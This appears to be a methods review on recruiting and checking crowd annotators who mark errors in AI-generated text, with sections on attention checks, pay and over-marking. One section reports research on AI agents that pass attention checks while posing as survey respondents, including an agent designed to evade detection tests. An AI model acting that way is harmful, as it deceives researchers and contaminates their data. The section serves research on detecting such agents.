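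Hakimi and colleagues had a similar experience in an early pilot. They asked ten workers a single question, whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was very low, at 0.18 on Fleiss' kappa. They then asked two questions instead: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement in the next pilot reached 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale. That pilot used different workers, who had passed a qualification round, so the new questions may not explain all of the improvement. A cleaner test would randomly split one pool of workers between the old and new instructions.

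In the hotel study, 76% of workers marked the planted error and 49% marked the clean highlight. If all the workers had ignored the content, they would have marked both about equally often, so at least some were responding to what they read. But the 27-point gap is small for such a blatant error, so inattention probably explains some of the failures.

### AI systems answering for workers

A high pass rate has also become harder to interpret, because an AI system may be answering instead of the worker. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system that completes surveys, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* reports that traditional attention checks caught only 2.3% of 526 runs of AI agents, programs that can operate a website on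 their own.

Prolific's own test found a smaller but still worrying problem. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared 125 people with five AI agents that each took a survey 25 times. It found that 86% of the people and 68% of the agent runs passed the instruction checks. Only one agent, which Prolific had built itself, failed at a significant rate, and some of the others did better than people. Removing everyone who failed would therefore have removed some real participants and kept most of the agent runs.

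Planted-error checks have the same weakness. Schmidtová and colleagues found that Gemma 3, like o3-mini, caught the error about the Hudson River. On the real items, however, GPT-4o over-marked heavily and o3-mini marked almost nothing, so AI-generated labels could appear as either over-marking or under-marking. If several workers consulted the same model, they would also agree more often, which would make the labels look more reliable than they are. Researchers would then be testing language models against labels that came partly from a language model.

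How often this happens depends on what counts as AI use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with some answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a platform. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second kind, and that running an agent undetected on a managed platform is much harder. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

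Help from chatbots is probably the most common of these. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting does not prove AI use, and marking spans involves less writing than answering such questions. Even so, an annotator can easily ask a chatbot to compare the source and the output, and has more to gain from doing so when the task requires written reasons.

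Fully automated responses appear to be rare on most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint led by Gordon, covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It found signs of AI agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like the output of older scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms had an effect several times larger than that of the suspected AI agents.

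Prolific funded that study and supplied the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined an invitation to take part, saying that the company had a financial stake and that outsiders could not examine the tool. An agroecologist who studies the integrity of survey data and was not involved in the study told the site that the work was rigorous.

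Zhang and colleagues, a separate team of university researchers, found a similar ranking with their own tests. On Prolific, 6% of responses failed at least one of their five best tests, compared with 9% to 20% on five other platforms and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The rate among people tested in person was 2.4%, which did not differ significantly from Prolific's. The higher figures may include people who broke the rules by pasting text or looking up answers, so they are not direct estimates of the number of agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes earlier research that traced many apparent bots to people abroad who knew little English and wanted the payment. Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers from the end of July 2026, so new projects have to recruit elsewhere.

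Platforms have responded with their own tests. Prolific introduced a check for AI-written answers in May 2025 and one for automated agents in February 2026. Gordon reports that the newer check correctly identified every person and every agent in the company's trial. Bradley (2026) adds in *The AI agent debate in online research* that Prolific verifies identity documents and refunds twice the cost of a response if an agent gets through. Another recruitment company, CloudResearch, reports that its system caught every one of more than 500 agent responses and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of people. Both results come from companies testing their own products. Prolific launched its checks for studies built in the survey tool Qualtrics, but span annotation usually runs in specialised software, so project managers should confirm that the protection covers their task.

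Detection also has limits that no company has overcome. Zhang and colleagues gave one designer full knowledge of their tests, and the agent that designer built went undetected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. That cost makes fraud unprofitable on short surveys but protects annotation tasks less when they pay more. Zhang and colleagues recommend using several different tests and changing them regularly.

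When agents are rare, even tests that flag few people can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 1,000 workers are agents, and a set of tests catches all of them but also flags 2.4% of people, the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person. The tests would flag 10 agents and about 24 people. If researchers withheld pay from every flagged worker, they would punish more than twice as many people as agents, so they should examine each worker's other answers first.

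## Recruiting, testing and paying annotators

Attention checks catch careless workers only after they have started on the real outputs. Researchers can prevent some of that waste by selecting annotators beforehand, usually in five steps:

1. Platform filters limit the task to, say, native English speakers with a good record.
2. A tutorial explains the guidelines and gives examples of each kind of error.
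3. In a qualification task, workers annotate a few outputs that the researchers have already annotated.
4. Feedback tells workers where their marks differed from the researchers' marks, and why.
5. Workers who did well enough go on to the main task, which still includes attention checks.

Many projects skip some of these steps. The hotel study, for instance, had filters and written instructions but no qualification task.

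### Filters and platforms

A common filter is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted. It is a weak signal because clients rarely reject work, so a careless worker can keep a high rate. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, however poor the answers.

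Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested the usual approval-rate threshold of 95%. They gave questionnaires to unfiltered workers, workers with approval rates of at least 95%, and "Masters", whom Amazon selects for good past work. Fewer than 20% of the unfiltered workers passed all five attention checks, and the 95% group did no better. At least 90% of the Masters passed. The questionnaires also asked everything twice in different words. Before the researchers applied their strictest checks, the average correlation between a worker's two sets of answers was about 0.7 for Masters and at most 0.2 for the other groups. The Masters' own approval rates averaged 99.67%, so a much higher threshold might work better, but they did not test one.

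The choice of platform seems to matter more than how workers are screened. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, asked people whether they agreed with each statement in 27 contradictory pairs, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Attentive people who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. Kay found a clear negative correlation for 85% of the pairs on Prolific and 78% on CloudResearch's Connect. On Mechanical Turk, 96% of the pairs correlated positively, a sign that many workers gave similar answers to everything. The result was the same among workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval rates above 95%. Attention checks removed 61% of these experienced workers, but about a quarter of the pairs still correlated positively among the rest.

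*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a short survey given to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%. Its tests flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using language models. Judgments of faithfulness vary similarly between groups of annotators. In StorySumm, a dataset of story summaries, Mechanical Turk workers judged 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for Upwork freelancers and 45% for the researchers.

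Some comparisons find little difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, hardly anyone on either platform failed more than one of three attention checks. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) found video quality ratings about equally reproducible on the two platforms, but its Mechanical Turk workers had already proved reliable in an earlier study. Together with the results for Masters, this suggests that Mechanical Turk has good workers whom an approval filter does not identify.

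OConnel (2025) notes that Prolific funded two comparisons that favoured it and that CloudResearch sponsored a response, but a college paid for Kay's study. Mechanical Turk no longer accepts new customers, so its record now matters mainly to people who use datasets built there.

Good survey data also doesn't guarantee good annotation. Surveys mostly require attention and honesty, whereas annotators must also compare two texts and apply detailed rules. The hotel study recruited through Prolific, and most of its workers still failed the checks. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend selecting individuals as well as platforms, by recruiting widely for a first study and inviting only the good participants to the main one. A qualification task can select annotators in the same way.

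### A qualification task with a 22% pass rate

Kasner and colleagues used a qualification test to choose annotators for 1,200 short texts about weather, phones and football. They recruited Prolific workers whose first language was English and who had more than 100 past submissions and an approval rate above 99%. After a detailed tutorial, each worker annotated five outputs, which the researchers had picked from twelve that all seven of them had annotated. To pass, workers needed an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' annotations. Of 230 workers, 50 passed (22%), and 45 of those accepted the main task.

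Workers did the main task in batches of 32 outputs, made up of 25 new ones and the seven of the original twelve that the researchers had not used in the test. Including those seven let the researchers keep comparing the workers' marks with their own. Each new output had at least one annotator, and 475 had a second.

The researchers' own average agreement was an F1 of 0.444 across all twelve outputs, which is below the pass mark, so a typical researcher scored against a colleague would have failed. The test may have been easier than this suggests, because the five test outputs may have been clearer than the other seven, and a key that combined several people's marks might be easier to match than one person's. Kasner and colleagues do not explain how they turned seven sets of marks into a key.

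A threshold like this selects people who mark text the way the researchers do, which is not quite the same as selecting people who are good at finding errors. In the museum example, the reference mark for the opening days is "every day". A worker who highlights only "day" has found the error but covered three of the nine characters. Precision is 1, recall is 0.33 and F1 is exactly 0.5, which is not enough to pass. If the test used the paper's default version of F1, a worker who chose "misleading" where the researchers chose "contradictory" would also have scored zero for that span. Selecting workers this way makes the marks more uniform, which is useful if the guidelines are good.

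Luck also plays a large part in such a short test. Workers in the main task made about 2.5 marks per output, so five outputs would have about twelve. As a rough model, suppose the score is the share of twelve marks that a worker gets right. A worker with a 44% chance of getting each mark right, similar to the researchers' agreement with each other, would score above half 24% of the time. If this were true of all 230 workers, about 55 would have passed, slightly more than the 50 who did. The pass rate alone therefore cannot show that the test separated good annotators from bad ones.

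A longer test would better separate stronger workers from weaker ones. In the same model, a worker with a 60% chance on each mark fails the five-output test a third of the time, but a twenty-output test only about 10% of the time. The worker with a 44% chance passes the five-output test 24% of the time and the twenty-output test 16% of the time.

### How accurate the selected workers were

Kasner and colleagues later examined 108 of the marks that the selected workers had made.

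| Verdict | Marks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Real problem, wrong category | 17 | 16% |
| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Undecidable | 7 | 6% |

The workers had passed a test that most people failed, but fewer than half of their marks were fully correct. The results look better for a project that only needs to locate errors, because 65% of the marks were on a real problem. The 95% interval for the share of incorrect marks is about 21% to 38%.

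The sample probably contained equal numbers from all six categories, as the researchers' sample of marks made by language models did. Those categories include repetition and awkward phrasing, so the figures may not hold for factual errors alone. The audit also did not cover errors that the workers missed.

The qualification task may explain some of the difference between this 29% and the 53% of audited spans that contained no error in the hotel study, but the texts, guidelines and auditors' standards also differed. Kasner and colleagues also had no marks on the main outputs from workers who failed the test, so they couldn't compare them with workers who passed. A project could measure the benefit by admitting a few randomly chosen workers who failed and having experts audit both groups' marks without knowing which group made them.

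### High agreement without evidence of correctness

An earlier project, *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023), used an even longer selection process to find reliable Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate summaries. It admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The qualification task began with training, and workers then had to summarise the instructions in their own words. Next, they read three documents, each with a summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether everything in it came from the document. The researchers accepted workers who passed an instruction check and made at most one mistake. Those workers moved on to an "endurance task" of about an hour, in which they rated how well each of 40 summaries captured the important information. Everyone who finished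 it joined the list of approved workers.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the instruction check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Accepted the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the main task within a week | 8 |

More than half of the 26 qualified workers left because they declined or did not finish the endurance task, not because they gave bad answers. One of the twelve who finished was still careless, usually submitting ratings in less time than it would take to read the article.

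The selected workers agreed with each other far more than untested workers did. In the main task, they rated how much information one summary shared with another, and the final eight reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53. Zhang, Mille and colleagues gave the same task to 276 workers who had met the platform filters but had not taken the tests, and these workers reached an alpha of 0.08. Removing those who had worked too fast or done very few items made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the tests helped select workers who agreed more than those selected by the filters alone.

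On 50 randomly chosen questions, the correlation between the selected workers' answers and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to tell whether the workers matched the experts well or not at all. Workers recruited separately through CloudResearch agreed significantly with the selected workers, but their correlation with the experts was only 0.08, and just as uncertain. Agreement between two groups of workers therefore does not show that either group is correct.

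A tutorial can lead workers to make the same mistake. Suppose the museum tutorial illustrates "contradictory" only with a wrong price. Every qualified worker might then agree that "Entry is free" is contradictory, although the guidelines call it misleading. A qualification task can catch this only if it includes such cases, so it should contain a misleading statement, a correct paraphrase and an output with no errors, as well as obvious mistakes.

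Feedback can correct the misunderstanding behind mistakes like these before a worker repeats them hundreds of times. Researchers could explain the rule to workers who narrowly fail and then test them on new outputs, since those who have already seen the answers could pass the same test from memory.

A test taken at home may also select people who use chatbots. GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts on the same 50 questions, so a worker who gave the test to a chatbot might well outscore people who did it honestly. Researchers could then exclude the people whose independent judgment they wanted to pay for.

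### Pay

Kasner and colleagues paid an average of £9.58 an hour for the qualification task, whether or not the worker passed, and £10.70 an hour for the main task. Zhang, Mille and colleagues paid $1 for their qualification task, equivalent to $2 an hour, and $7.50 an hour for the endurance task. Paying properly for the test is fairer to the many people who fail it. It probably also attracts better candidates, since people with other options have little reason to take a long, badly paid test.

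*Testing the testing effect on prolific* cites research in which fair pay reduced dropout and improved engagement. Pay might also affect whether people use AI for the work. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) are studying economic influences on AI use among about 3,000 Prolific participants in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial due to run until the end of December 2026. The arguments below about how the form of pay affects marking are based on reasoning about incentives, not on annotation experiments.

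An hourly rate on Prolific is effectively a fixed fee based on the expected time, so it rewards speed as pay per output does. At $0.50 per output, a worker who takes the average of 129 seconds earns about $14 an hour, while one who takes 40 seconds earns $45. Marking nothing is usually fastest, so a fixed fee leads to under-marking. It can also cause over-marking on long sources, because it encourages search shortcuts. Some workers may also add a mark or two to appear diligent.

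Pay per error found pushes much more clearly towards over-marking, because a worker gains from every doubtful mark. Suppose a worker earns a reward *r* for each correct mark and loses a penalty *c* for each false one. If the worker thinks a span has probability *p* of being a real error, marking it pays when:

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (*r* + *c*)

If wrong marks carry no penalty, workers gain by marking any span that has some chance of being an error. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct mark, they should mark only spans that are more likely than not to be errors. If the penalty is three times the reward, they should mark only spans with more than a 75% chance of being errors. Researchers can score marks this way only on hidden outputs with known answers, and taking penalties from a bonus is fairer than taking them from basic pay.

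For the same reason, bonuses for passing attention checks should depend on clean checks as well as planted errors, as the hotel study's bonus did. A bonus for agreeing with other annotators, however, rewards workers for guessing what most people will mark, even when the workers themselves think the majority is wrong.

### When selection is worth the cost

Testing people who will never do the main task is expensive. Zhang, Mille and colleagues spent $514 to find twelve workers, or about $43 per worker and $64 for each of the eight who finished the main task. If Kasner and colleagues' tutorial and test took 20 minutes, they paid about £730 in wages to test 230 people, compared with roughly £820 for the main task.

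Even so, testing first can be cheaper than discarding bad work later. Let *p* be the share of workers who pass, *t* the length of the tutorial and test, measured in outputs, and *m* the number of real outputs that each qualified worker annotates. If every output costs the same, the cost of one usable annotation, in units of the cost of annotating one output, is:

- testing first: 1 + *t* ÷ (*p* × *m*)
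- discarding afterwards: 1 ÷ *p*

Testing first is cheaper when *m* is greater than *t* ÷ (1 − *p*). With the hotel study's pass rate of 33% and a test as long as ten outputs, testing first breaks even at about 15 outputs per person. If each qualified worker annotated 40 highlights, a usable annotation would cost about 1.8 units, compared with 3 units for discarding afterwards. With eight highlights per person, as in the study, testing first would cost 4.8 units per usable annotation. The calculation assumes that both methods identify equally good workers and that they stay careful after the test.

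Bad workers also affect which platform is cheaper. Kay cites research from 2023 in which a high-quality respondent cost $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific, assuming the same basic pay. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, gives a much larger difference, with a cost of $74.43 on "marketplace" platforms and $8.26 on "direct panels", but Prolific has an interest in that result.

Selection also means that fewer workers each annotate a larger share of the dataset. Kasner and colleagues' 45 workers annotated an average of 37 new outputs each, so one worker with an odd habit would affect about 2% of the annotations. If eight workers shared the work equally, that would be 12.5%. Cohen and colleagues describe a trade-off in survey research, where the platforms with the best data tend to have less representative participants. Representativeness matters less for factual errors than for opinions,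 because the aim is to apply the guidelines correctly rather than to reflect public views. It matters more for judgments that depend on the reader, such as what counts as "close" to a hotel.

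## Marks on correct text: measuring and reducing them

Workers who pass a qualification task still mark correct text as wrong. Kasner and colleagues judged 29% of their selected workers' marks to be incorrect, and experts in the hotel study found no error in 32 of 60 marked spans. Most remedies for this over-marking also lead annotators to miss more real errors, so researchers need to measure both.

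### Misplaced marks and false marks

A mark on a real error can still have the wrong boundaries or category. In *Cost-efficient Crowdsourcing for Span-based Sequence Labeling*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared how crowd workers and experts marked expressions of opinion in Chinese social media posts about Covid-19. About 75% of the crowd's annotations contained a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe three basic kinds: shifted spans, where both ends have moved in the same direction; expanded spans, where one end has moved outwards; and shrunken spans, where one end has moved inwards.

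The table applies these to the museum summary, where the correct mark for the opening days is "every day", with the category "contradictory". Each mark is scored against that one error, with partial credit for overlap and without regard to category.

| Mark | Problem | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opens every" | Shifted | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| "opens every day" | Expanded | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
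| "every" | Shrunken | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| "every day", not checkable | Wrong category | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "old customs building" | Over-marking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the worker who highlighted "old customs building" over-marked. The others noticed that something was wrong with the opening days, and a project that only needs to know which sentences contain errors could use their marks unchanged.

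Wang and colleagues' three kinds all start from a span that an expert marked, so they cover misplaced marks and missed errors (spans that have shrunk to nothing), but not marks on a text that has no errors. A span that has shifted too far is ambiguous. For example, a worker who highlights "It opens" has probably noticed that the opening days are wrong, but a score based on overlap counts one false mark and one missed error.

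Very long marks are partly over-marking. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an expert marked five short phrases and a crowd worker highlighted the whole sentence. Spans of more than 15 Chinese characters made up 4% of the mistakes, although the average span was five words long. Counting statements rather than spans deals with such cases, because a highlight over the entire museum summary would count as three real errors and one false mark.

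Over-marking also seems to affect established datasets. When Huang and Lane tested GPT-5-mini on their pooled collection, it missed 2,524 of the spans that people had marked. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to explain each miss, and it attributed 64% of the misses to annotator error. Those spans, about 1,600 in total, make up 16% of all the human marks. The estimate is rough because no expert confirmed GPT-5.4's explanations, and it excludes any false marks that GPT-5-mini also made. For some datasets, Huang and Lane had also used GPT-5 to find the source text after annotation, so the annotators may have relied on different evidence.

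### Why rare errors make it worse

The same annotator produces a larger share of false marks when errors are rare, because there is more correct text to mark by mistake. If *e* is the share of statements that are wrong:

precision = recall × *e* ÷ [recall × *e* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *e*)]

The table shows an annotator with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% who checks 1,000 statements.

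| Statements that are wrong | Real errors marked | Correct statements marked | Precision | Share of statements marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 31% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 17% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 10.7% |

As the last column shows, a model that cut its errors from 30% of statements to 5% would seem to have cut them by only a little more than half. An annotator can keep precision at 80% with a false-alarm rate of almost 9% when 30% of statements are wrong, but the rate must fall to about 1% when 5% are wrong.

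Error rates vary widely between datasets. In Huang and Lane's collection, the share of words that people marked ranged from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in a set of summaries from much older systems. Precision measured on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of precision on another, even with the same workers and instructions.

Pilots can be misleading for the same reason if researchers fill them with errors to save money. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) had people check step-by-step solutions written by a language model. For each task, its researchers chose 255 solutions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones, to get as many mistakes as possible from a limited budget. They reported results separately for the two groups. If 85% of statements were wrong, the annotator in the table would have a precision of 98%, which would hide the over-marking.

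An output is also more likely to get a false mark the longer it is. With a false-alarm rate of 10% per statement, an output with four correct statements has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting at least one false mark, and an output with ten has a 65% chance. Researchers who compare clean checks of different lengths should first convert the results to a rate per statement.

### Ability and readiness to mark

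An annotator may over-mark because of difficulty telling errors from correct text, or because of a tendency to mark when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding tumours in scans, measures these separately. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the ability to tell the two apart, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence a person needs before marking:

- *d′* = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)
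- *c* = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A negative *c* means that the annotator leans towards marking text, and a positive *c* means that the annotator leans towards leaving it alone. The three annotators below have the same ability, with a *d′* of 2.1.

| Annotator | *c* | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 5% of statements are wrong |
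|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks anything doubtful | −0.22 | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| Marks likely errors | 0.22 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Marks only near-certain errors | 0.99 | 53% | 2% | 58% |

An instruction to skip anything uncertain could turn the most eager of these annotators into the most cautious. The annotator's precision would triple without any improvement at the task, and the share of errors they miss would rise from 10% to 47%.

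Experiments on visual search show that sensitivity and criterion can change separately. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, filming people changed their criterion but had no statistically significant effect on their sensitivity. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, being at risk of an electric shock increased people's sensitivity but did not affect their criterion.

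Instructions can have a similar effect, at least on language models. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, GPT-5-mini judged 900 answers under two definitions of an error. One included any claim that a short reference answer did not support. The other included only claims that were false or contradicted the reference, with a note that a claim's absence from the reference was not a contradiction. People had labelled the same answers for truth.

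Under the broad definition, GPT-5-mini flagged 51% of the correct answers and missed 4% of the wrong ones. Under the narrow definition, it flagged 12% of the correct answers and missed 16% of the wrong ones. Its criterion therefore moved from −0.91 to 0.11, while its *d′* rose only from about 1.8 to 2.2. The narrow definition mainly made the model less likely to flag any answer, and some of the rise in *d′* was expected because that definition matched what the human labels measured. With the same change, Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, flagged too few answers. The share of correct answers it flagged fell from 43% to 5%, but the share of wrong answers it missed rose from 27% to 65%.

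### Expecting errors to be there

People hired to find errors may reasonably assume that there are errors to find. Most of the evidence on how such expectations affect judgment comes from experiments with images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare (a standardised difference in criterion of 1.8), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true effect on the criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

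This suggests that annotators will mark more when they expect frequent errors and miss more when they expect few. But the effect was stronger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, and most annotators get no such feedback. Without it, the effect may even reverse. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment in which people judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Annotators working through a nearly error-free dataset might similarly start to count loose paraphrases as errors. Caruso and colleagues note that the reversal has been unreliable in more realistic search tasks, where removing feedback tends only to weaken the usual effect.

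Wolfe's own experiment is more relevant to the design of training. On a labelling app, 803 people judged whether pictures of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They worked in blocks of 80 pictures, of which either 20% or 50% showed melanoma, and some blocks gave feedback after every answer. Wolfe examined 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks. After a block with feedback, people were readier to report melanoma in the next block if 50% of the pictures had shown it, and less ready if 20% had. The effects were small to moderate, but they lasted through the whole next block and did not depend on the delay between blocks. Blocks without feedback had little or no influence on the next.

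If the same is true of text, a qualification task that gives feedback on outputs full of errors would teach workers to over-mark. A realistic mix of correct and incorrect outputs would reduce this, but could make workers miss more errors. The choice between them depends on whether over-marking or missed errors would do more harm to the dataset.

Planted errors might also lead annotators to expect more errors. Suppose 5% of real outputs contain errors, and a batch consists of nine real outputs and one planted error. On average, 14.5% of the outputs in the batch contain errors, about three times the real rate. This may help annotators stay alert, but studies of image search suggest a drawback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback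 worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with known targets gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

A project can measure how workers' expectations affect their marks by mixing in passages that people wrote. Dou and colleagues did this without telling workers which paragraphs were human-written, and the workers marked errors in those too. With its best settings, GPT-3 produced text with about as few marked errors as the human text. The marks on human text provide a baseline, but they don't measure only over-marking, because human writers also make mistakes. They are even harder to interpret when workers check a summary against its source article, because journalists often add facts that the article does not contain.

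### Unclear rules and true additions

Vague categories give annotators a reason to mark almost anything, as the hotel study's "misleading" category did. Clearer guidelines help but cannot settle every case. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), the researchers revised the guidelines based on the mistakes and disagreements of 17 annotators in a pilot. Three annotators then marked each example in the full dataset, but they still agreed only moderately on whether a response contained any error (Fleiss' kappa between 0.39 and 0.55).

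Agreement was higher in *HalluVerse25* (2025), where two trained native speakers per language labelled edited sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish, with Cohen's kappa between 0.72 and 0.81. Their task was much narrower, however. They saw each edited sentence next to the original, so they could spot the change immediately and only had to decide what kind of error, if any, it was.

Annotators may also mark subjective or promotional wording as an error, because no source can prove that a hotel is "a local gem". Guidelines can tell them to ignore praise, but praise often includes a factual claim. In "A peaceful retreat steps from the beach", for example, "steps from the beach" is an error if the beach is 5 km away. An annotator who skips all promotional phrases would miss this error, so the guidelines should exempt only the opinion in a phrase.

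Some projects give doubtful cases a separate label. Dou and colleagues' workers could choose "Needs Google" for claims they would have to look up, and the researchers left those marks out of their error counts. FaithBench, one of the datasets in Huang and Lane's collection, let annotators call a span questionable, benign or unwanted. Such distinctions are easily lost when others reuse the data, as when Huang and Lane had to convert these labels to yes or no. A label for doubtful cases can also hide real errors if workers choose it to avoid a difficult decision.

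Annotators may also confuse "unsupported" with "false". This causes over-marking when the project measures truth, because annotators mark true statements that the reference text doesn't mention. It causes under-marking when the project measures faithfulness to a source, because they leave true but unsupported additions unmarked.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* tested the first of these with automatic labels. The researchers started with 140 answers that two people had judged error-free. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its core without adding or rewriting any words. For example, in an answer about which city the River Yarra flows through, it deleted the statement that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. People checked the shortened answers and rejected two, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers.

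GPT-5-mini then checked both versions using the broad definition of an error. It wrongly flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening removed false flags from 45 answers and introduced them in four others.

The experiment shows that adding true details makes a false flag more likely, but not that these details are riskier than other text. Deleting the details also removed about 68% of the words. If every word carried the same risk of a false flag, shortening the answers that much would cut the rate from 52.9% to about 22%, close to the actual result. The experiment also doesn't show how often people make this mistake. GPT-5-mini was following instructions that defined any unsupported claim as an error, whereas human annotators might use common sense and leave an obviously true detail unmarked.

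Workers may also mark a fact as unsupported because they failed to find it in a long source, and changing the definition of an error would not prevent this.

### Remedies and their side effects

The evidence for most remedies is indirect, because projects tend to adopt several at once. A project can test a single remedy by giving it to a random half of its workers and comparing the two groups' recall and false-alarm rates on outputs with known answers. If the remedy lowers both, it may only have made workers more cautious. Detecting a drop in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% would take about 430 correct statements per group, and more in practice because judgments by the same worker tend to be similar.

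**An explicit "no error" answer** tells workers that finding nothing is acceptable. It should have only one meaning. In *HalluVerse25*, annotators used the label 0 for both error-free and ungrammatical sentences, so a 0 did not always mean that the text was correct. The option is also not enough by itself. The hotel study's form had a box for clean text, but about half the workers still marked the clean highlight. The option can also cause under-marking, because ticking a box is the quickest way to finish. Asking for a decision on every sentence removes that shortcut but takes longer.

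A tutorial should include correct text as well as errors, so that workers learn what to leave unmarked. It should show correct paraphrases, rounded numbers and acceptable praise, and explain why each is fine. Wolfe's results suggest that the share of correct examples matters most in practice rounds with feedback. Too many could make workers miss errors, especially subtle ones. A tutorial could therefore explain the error categories with plenty of errors, then give a practice round with a mix closer to that of the real task. The same examples may not work for language models, since showing a model a correct highlight backfired for Schmidtová and colleagues.

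*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* asked annotators to mark the smallest span that would have to change for the response to agree with the source. This rule prevents annotators from extending a mark into correct text around an error. It might also prevent some false marks, since an annotator who tries to decide which word of "old customs building" needs changing may realise that none does. But the rule is hard to apply to omissions. "Entry is free" is misleading because it leaves out the other days, and an annotator who can't find a wrong word may leave it unmarked. Short spans from different annotators are also less likely to overlap. If three annotators notice the error in "It opens every day" and mark "opens", "every" and "day" respectively, no word gets a majority, so a majority vote would discard the error.

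Requiring a written reason for each mark may make a worker reconsider it, and the reason helps reviewers find false marks quickly. Language models sometimes give reasons that contradict their own marks. In one case from *LEMON* (2026), which used a model to label errors automatically, the model listed a statement as an error and then explained that the original text supported it. The software used only the list, so the false mark stayed. Kasner and colleagues saw similar contradictions, but in *LEMON* they affected only 1.7% of marked spans, so checking for them would remove few false marks.

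Requiring workers to write a reason for each mark makes marking take longer. If each reason took 20 seconds to write, Kasner and colleagues' crowd workers would have needed almost 40% longer per output, and a worker on a fixed fee could avoid the extra time by marking less. Dou and colleagues required a reason for every mark, but they also paid far more per text and gave workers $40 to take a long qualification task, with a pass mark of 90 out of 100. Their experience is a poor guide to what would happen in a low-paid task. Multiple-choice reasons would take less time but reveal less about the worker's thinking.

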